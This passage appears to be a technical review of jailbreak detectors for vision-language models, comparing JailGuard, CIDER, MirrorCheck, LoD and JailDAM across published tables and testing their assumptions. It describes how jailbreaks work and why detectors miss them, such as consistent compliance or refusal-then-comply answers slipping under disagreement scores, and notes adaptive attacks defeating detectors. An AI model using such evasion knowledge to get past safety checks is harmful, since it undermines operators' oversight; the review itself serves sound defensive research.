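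The basic assumption is that a small change to an input will alter the model's output more if the input is an attack than if it is legitimate. This held for many static attacks on classifiers, but squeezing barely changed the output for BIM images that lay deep in the wrong class.

For jailbreaks, one would expect it to work better on perturbation-based attacks, which depend on exact pixel values, than on content-based ones, which depend on something the model can still see after the change. The five attacks that Shuang Liang and colleagues used include both kinds. MML hides the request in an encoded form that the model has to decode, and JOOD turns it into an unfamiliar kind of input. HADES combines a specially constructed image with some perturbation, and they class it with the content-based attacks. VAJM perturbs the image, while UMK perturbs the image and adds an optimised piece of text.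 The table gives the ROC-AUC for each attack, where guessing would score 50%:

| Detector | Model | MML (content) | JOOD (content) | HADES (mainly content) | VAJM (perturbation) | UMK (perturbation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailGuard | LLaVA-1.6 | 61.6% | 79.2% | 78.1% | 72.3% | 73.4% |
| JailGuard | Qwen2.5-VL | 26.6% | 70.0% | 60.6% | 53.6% | 52.2% |
| JailGuard | CogVLM | 52.8% | 76.6% | 67.2% | 90.2% | 81.9% |
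| CIDER | LLaVA-1.6 | 24.1% | 74.0% | 59.8% | 34.9% | 32.6% |
| CIDER | Qwen2.5-VL | 25.4% | 74.0% | 74.0% | 84.4% | 50.2% |
| CIDER | CogVLM | 20.7% | 76.4% | 56.5% | 42.7% | 13.1% |
| MirrorCheck | LLaVA-1.6 | 51.1% | 49.9% | 44.2% | 93.3% | 37.2% |
| MirrorCheck | Qwen2.5-VL | 71.2% | 55.3% | 53.5% | 36.2% | 26.8% |
| MirrorCheck | CogVLM | 59.7% | 52.3% | 41.8% | 61.9% | 73.2% |

JailGuard shows the expected pattern on CogVLM, where it averages 86% on perturbation-based attacks and 66% on content-based ones. Its averages on the other two models are nearly equal, at about 73% for both kinds on LLaVA and 53% and 52% on Qwen. MirrorCheck has the best result in the table, 93.3% on VAJM, but it scored only 37.2% on UMK with the same model.

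In 14 of the 45 cases the ROC-AUC is below 50%, so the detector tended to rate the attack as more normal than a harmless question. CIDER did this on LLaVA and CogVLM for both perturbation-based attacks, the kind it was designed to catch. This fits the explanation suggested earlier that its false alarms occur because denoising reduces the similarity more for a harmless question than for a harmful request.

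Some of JailGuard's low scores reflect less badly on the method. Its developers kept only attacks that had succeeded, while Shuang Liang and colleagues appear to count every attacked input. If the model refuses both the original request and every changed version, there is no working attack for the changes to break. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection* reports that Qwen refused most variants of the perturbation-based jailbreaks. LLaVA, by contrast, often obeyed every variant of the typed instructions.

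Xiaoyu Zhang and colleagues built 18 operations for changing inputs in JailGuard, 16 random and two aimed at selected parts of a text, and found that the choice of operation greatly affected detection of different attacks. The assumption that jailbreaks are fragile therefore holds for some combinations of attack, model and operation, but not for jailbreaks in general, or even for perturbation-based ones.

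### Small changes leave the meaning of a legitimate input intact

A changed answer is a useful warning only if the answer for a legitimate input would have stayed the same. Squeezing nearly met this condition on classifiers, where a median filter lowered ImageNet accuracy by about four percentage points. A truck is still recognisable after a little blurring. But people also ask vision-language models to read a serial number or compare two lines in a chart, and those answers may depend on details that blurring removes.

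JailGuard's changes are also much harsher than a median filter. For each of its eight variants it chooses rotation 34% of the time and blurring 45% of the time, so the chances that at least one variant gets each treatment are

$$1 - 0.66^8 \approx 96\% \text{ for rotation}, \qquad 1 - 0.55^8 \approx 99\% \text{ for blurring}$$

JailGuard can rotate an image by up to 180 degrees. Since it uses the largest divergence between any two answers, a single variant that the model misreads can cause a false alarm.

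*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection* traces many of JailGuard's false alarms on Qwen to rotation. They occurred on VizWiz, a collection of photographs and questions from blind people, where rotating a photograph could change the model's answer. In one example, the user asked the model to read a blurry CAPTCHA. The model read a different string of letters each time, and JailGuard flagged the request. The model was partly guessing, so its answers might have varied even if the image had stayed the same.

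The paper's overall results for JailGuard were:

| Model | Detection rate | False positive rate | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 86.0% | 35.3% | 77.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 64.1% | 51.9% | 44.0% |
| InternVL3 | 60.0% | 21.6% | 76.2% |

Only the InternVL3 false positive rate is close to the 20.7% that JailGuard's developers measured on MiniGPT-4. The detector flagged more than half of the harmless inputs on Qwen. Rotation can't explain all of these errors, because 550 of the 1,000 harmless inputs were text without an image, and JailGuard changes text in other ways.

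Neither paper gives separate results for charts, but charts should cause similar trouble. Posterization can give two lines the same colour, and blurring can make axis labels unreadable.

The assumption that changes such as blurring won't alter a model's answers about harmless images is reasonable for questions about the general content of a scene, but it fails for questions about text and fine detail. A defender could choose gentler changes, but these would also let through more jailbreaks that rely on the image's content. A blur that leaves a street sign readable will usually leave typed instructions readable too.

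### One number can capture the disagreement

Feature squeezing reduces the difference between two prediction vectors to a single distance, which makes sense because both vectors list the same classes. JailGuard also produces a single score, but from free text, and assumes that attacks will score higher than legitimate inputs. The score measures how much the answers vary, and answers can vary or agree for several reasons:

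| Model's answers to the variants | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless and similar | low | correctly accepted |
| Harmless but different | high | false alarm |
| A mixture of refusals and forbidden answers | high | correctly flagged |
| Forbidden answers every time | low | attack missed |
| Refusals every time | low | attack missed by the score, though the model stays safe |
| Refusals, some of which continue with a forbidden answer | low | attack missed |

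*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection* gives an example of consistent compliance in which a user asked how to predict people's personalities from their facial features. The model answered every variant in much the same way, so JailGuard classified the request as safe.

Consistent refusals are less dangerous, and the original JailGuard catches them with a separate rule for refusal phrases. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection* doesn't mention this rule when describing its rebuilt version. If the rebuilt version left the rule out, the published detection rates are too low, though the omission wouldn't affect detection of consistent compliance.

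The last row of the table comes from an attack that tells the model to begin with a moral lecture and then ignore its rules. One answer was a plain refusal, while another opened with a similar refusal and then gave the forbidden content. JailGuard averages the word vectors of each answer, so a long shared opening makes the two averages similar.

A simple calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that the average vectors for refusal text and forbidden text have the same length and are perpendicular, so that their similarity is 0. If refusal text makes up 80% of the mixed answer, its similarity to a plain refusal is

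$$\frac{0.8}{\sqrt{0.8^2 + 0.2^2}} \approx 0.97$$

With three plain refusals and one such mixed answer, the largest divergence is about 0.0004, well below JailGuard's threshold of 0.025 for images. Real texts share many common words, so their vectors would be even more alike.

The opposite problem, harmless answers that differ widely, should be worse for open-ended questions. Shuang Liang and colleagues ran their comparison again with the same attacks but took the harmless inputs from MM-Vet v2. That benchmark asks for free-form answers that often combine several skills, while SEED-Bench consists of multiple-choice questions. The table gives the average ROC-AUC over the five attacks, first with SEED-Bench and then with MM-Vet v2:

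| Detector | LLaVA-1.6 | Qwen2.5-VL | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailGuard | 72.9% → 48.1% | 52.6% → 41.8% | 73.7% → 60.0% |
| CIDER | 45.1% → 39.4% | 61.6% → 49.0% | 41.8% → 41.4% |
| MirrorCheck | 55.2% → 54.6% | 49.0% → 43.9% | 57.8% → 57.6% |

JailGuard lost between 11 and 25 points and did no better than guessing on two of the three models. MirrorCheck, which asks for a caption whatever the user's question is, lost about five points at most. This is consistent with varied answers causing JailGuard's errors, but there may be other causes, since CIDER doesn't use the model's answers and still lost almost 13 points on Qwen.

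A single disagreement score is therefore a poor substitute for checking what the answers contain. It works when a jailbreak succeeds on some variants of the prompt but fails on others, and when harmless questions have one natural answer, but an operator can't count on either condition.

JailGuard is also slow, taking 15 to 21 seconds per input in tests by Shuang Liang and colleagues, compared with about one second for CIDER and two to three for MirrorCheck. JailGuard's developers had estimated one or two seconds when a system processes all eight variants together, so the longer times may come from running them one after another.

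### A threshold set on legitimate data will transfer

Feature squeezing and MagNet set their thresholds using legitimate images, on the assumption that the false positive rate would be about the same on new images. That assumption held reasonably well for classifiers, where the new images came from the same dataset. Users of a vision-language model can send almost any image and question, so their inputs may be quite different from the data used to set the threshold.

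Shuang Liang and colleagues tested this by setting each detector's threshold on MOAT, a benchmark with about 200 image questions. They chose the value that 90% of these harmless inputs stayed below, then applied it to SEED-Bench and the five attacks. They report the F1 score, which combines precision and the detection rate. When a test has equal numbers of attacks and harmless inputs, with detection rate $d$ and false positive rate $f$, it equals

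$$F_1 = \frac{2d}{1 + d + f}$$

They also measured the detection rate with the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate on SEED-Bench itself, which removes the problem of transfer. The table gives averages over the five attacks:

| Detector | F1 with the MOAT threshold: LLaVA-1.6, Qwen2.5-VL, CogVLM | Detection rate at 1% false positives: LLaVA-1.6, Qwen2.5-VL, CogVLM |
|---|---|---|
| JailGuard | 0.17, 0.14, 0.30 | 11.0%, 1.5%, 20.9% |
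| CIDER | 0.07, 0.14, 0.22 | 2.4%, 4.2%, 1.3% |
| MirrorCheck | 0.29, 0.17, 0.31 | 1.8%, 0.8%, 0.4% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.70, 0.45, 0.63 | 49.1%, 8.7%, 49.9% |
| GradSafe | 0.60, 0.92, 0.51 | 56.8%, 84.6%, 41.1% |
| LoD | 0.99, 0.99, 1.00 | 99.9%, 99.9%, 100% |

JailGuard's F1 scores correspond to detection rates of roughly 7% to 20% if its false positive rate stayed at 10% or below. With its built-in threshold, JailGuard caught 86% of the malicious inputs in the other paper's test on LLaVA but also flagged 35% of the harmless ones. The two tests used different inputs, but neither threshold gives both a high detection rate and few false alarms.

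Threshold transfer is only part of the problem. MirrorCheck had a ROC-AUC of 93.3% for VAJM attacks on LLaVA, but it caught only 8.3% of them at a 1% false positive rate. Even a perfectly transferred threshold would not have made it useful to an operator who needs few false alarms.

LoD, by contrast, ranks inputs very well but still has trouble with transfer. Its F1 scores are nearly perfect on SEED-Bench, and its average ROC-AUC stays between 96.8% and 98.2% when the harmless inputs come from MM-Vet v2. The published reconstruction errors nevertheless suggest that its threshold would not suit MM-Vet v2:

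| Model | LoD's threshold | Average error on harmless SEED-Bench inputs | Average error on harmless MM-Vet v2 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 0.075 | 0.010 | 0.107 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.071 | 0.008 | 0.106 |
| CogVLM | 0.041 | 0.002 | 0.080 |

On all three models, the average score of harmless inputs from MM-Vet v2 is above the threshold, so LoD would probably flag a large share of them. The ROC-AUC is still high because most attacks score even higher. A better threshold therefore exists, but the defender couldn't have found it using MOAT.

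One of the new detectors in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection* has a similar problem. Its ROC-AUC on LLaVA is 98.6%, but its false positive rate averages 15.2% with a threshold chosen on data held out from training. The paper suggests that an operator could set a stricter threshold to keep the false positive rate below 1%, but this would again require validation data that resemble what users send.

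A threshold can also produce more false positives on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about making a bomb-shaped cake. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this on text-only models in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*. They set each detector's threshold for a false positive rate of 5% on ordinary prompts, then measured the rate on the dangerous-sounding ones. It rose from 5% to 32% for a detector called HSF and from 4% to 55% for SelfDefend, which uses a second language model to help judge requests.

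The rate rose only from 5% to 6% for HiddenDetect and fell from 6% to 4% for SmoothLLM. Like JailGuard, SmoothLLM makes several altered copies of a prompt. Alarming words don't necessarily make a model's answers unstable, so detectors that compare answers may have an advantage on prompts that contain them. But SmoothLLM did not have to handle images, and alarming words are only one of many ways new data can differ from old.

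In April 2026, *SALLIE* reported an F1 of 0.11 for HiddenDetect on visual attacks, while *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection* reported a ROC-AUC of 90.1% for the same detector on LLaVA. The two papers used different test sets, and an F1 score alone doesn't show whether the detector ranked inputs poorly or used a poor threshold. Even so, an operator shouldn't expect a threshold to work on a new model or a new kind of question without checking it on local data.

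### Normal inputs form a region that a model can learn

MagNet assumed that an autoencoder trained on normal images would reproduce other images badly. This helped protect classifiers against many static attacks, though later work found that autoencoders can reproduce some very unusual images well. In jailbreak detection, the more common problem is harmless input of a kind missing from the autoencoder's training data.

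*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection* trained JailDAM's autoencoder on 80% of the MM-Vet benchmark and tested it on the rest, together with jailbreaks from a collection called MM-SafetyBench. The test was then repeated with two new sources of harmless inputs, medical images with questions and plain text instructions:

| Harmless inputs in the test | ROC-AUC | Precision | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
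| MM-Vet only | 91.3% | 94.9% | 97.6% |
| MM-Vet, medical images and text instructions | 70.6% | 56.9% | 94.5% |

JailDAM still caught most of the attacks, but 43% of its alarms were now false. The average reconstruction error was 0.099 for MM-Vet inputs, 0.158 for the attacks and 0.166 for the medical images, so harmless questions about medical scans looked slightly more suspicious on average than jailbreaks. The text instructions had lower errors, so not every new kind of input causes the problem.

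Tests that take all their harmless inputs from one benchmark can hide this weakness. To show this, the paper built two very simple detectors that measure how far an input's internal state in LLaVA lies from the states of harmless training examples. On JailDAM's test, where the harmless training and test inputs both come from MM-Vet v2, the detectors achieved ROC-AUCs of 96.4% and 99.4%, compared with 95.5% for JailDAM. A region learned from one benchmark can be enough to recognise other harmless inputs from it, but it doesn't cover everything people might reasonably ask.

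The paper's solution is to model malicious inputs as well. One of its detectors, KCD, compares the distances from an input's internal representation $z$ to its $k$-th nearest harmless and malicious examples:

$$s(z) = \|z - z_{(k)}^{\text{harmless}}\|_2 - \|z - z_{(k)}^{\text{malicious}}\|_2$$

with $k = 50$ by default. An unfamiliar medical question may be far from both groups, in which case the two distances partly cancel and the score stays moderate. MagNet and JailDAM have only the distance from normal data, so they treat everything far away as suspicious.

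The paper also applied this idea to JailDAM by adding a second autoencoder trained on malicious inputs. On the mixed test set, the ROC-AUC rose from 78.9% to 91.5% and the detection rate from 70.6% to 93.4%, but the false positive rate fell only from 27.1% to 24.4%. The description of the rebuilt JailDAM does not mention the list of harmful concepts that the original uses, so the original might have done better than 78.9%.

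KCD achieved a ROC-AUC of 97.7% on LLaVA at its best layer, with a detection rate of 94.1% and a false positive rate of 10.1%. *SALLIE* provides some independent support, reporting that KCD reached an F1 of 0.97 on visual attacks against the open model Phi-3.5 with no false alarms on harmless visual inputs. *SALLIE*'s own detector caught all 646 visual attacks in that test but flagged 34% of the harmless visual inputs.

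These gains require examples of attacks, which MagNet was designed to work without. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection* tested its detectors on conversations that become harmful only gradually. Without any training examples of this kind, their accuracy was only 11.2%, but five to ten examples improved it greatly. A defender can therefore respond quickly to a new attack, but only after noticing it.

The detector's accuracy also depends heavily on how it represents its inputs. When Shuang Liang and colleagues trained the same kind of autoencoder on raw activations from all layers instead of LoD's safety scores, its average ROC-AUC dropped from above 99.9% to between 15.1% and 48.3%, depending on the model, which is worse than guessing. The autoencoder works when another component has already removed most information unrelated to safety. They built that component by training a classifier for each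 layer on harmless and harmful requests, but not on jailbreaks.

A model can learn a useful region of normal inputs if someone first chooses the right features and the harmless inputs stay similar to the training data. The broader assumption that anything outside the region is probably an attack does not hold for a system that receives new kinds of harmless requests every day.

### The attacker does not know the detector

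Detection rates measured against static attacks apply only to attackers who don't know which detector they face. For image classifiers, adaptive attacks reduced some high detection rates to almost zero. Jailbreak detectors are no easier to keep secret, since papers describe their designs and often their exact settings, and anyone can download the open models used to test them.

Detectors can lose much or all of their ability to recognise jailbreaks when attackers design their attacks with the detector in mind. In recent adaptive evaluations, Hangtao Zhang and colleagues found this for four detectors on text-only models, and Kao, Yu and colleagues (2024) found it for their own image detector in *The Great Contradiction Showdown*.

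Few papers on detectors for vision-language models test them against adaptive attacks. JailGuard's adaptive test covers only text, and MirrorCheck's only ten images. CIDER's detection rates all come from static attacks. In their overview of detectors, Hangtao Zhang and colleagues credit JailGuard, but not HiddenDetect, JailDAM or LoD, with covering adaptive attacks. Shuang Liang and colleagues, who developed LoD, acknowledge that their evaluation cannot account for attacks aimed at the model's internal representations, and leave such tests to future work.

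Hangtao Zhang and colleagues also attacked their own new detector, which still caught 76% of the jailbreaks on one text model and 85% on another. That is far better than the four older detectors did, but it was the developers' own test, and outside testers often broke image-classifier defences that had passed their developers' adaptive tests. There is not yet a strong adaptive test of detectors that compare a vision-language model's outputs, so the published detection rates for these detectors apply only to attackers who don't try to evade them.
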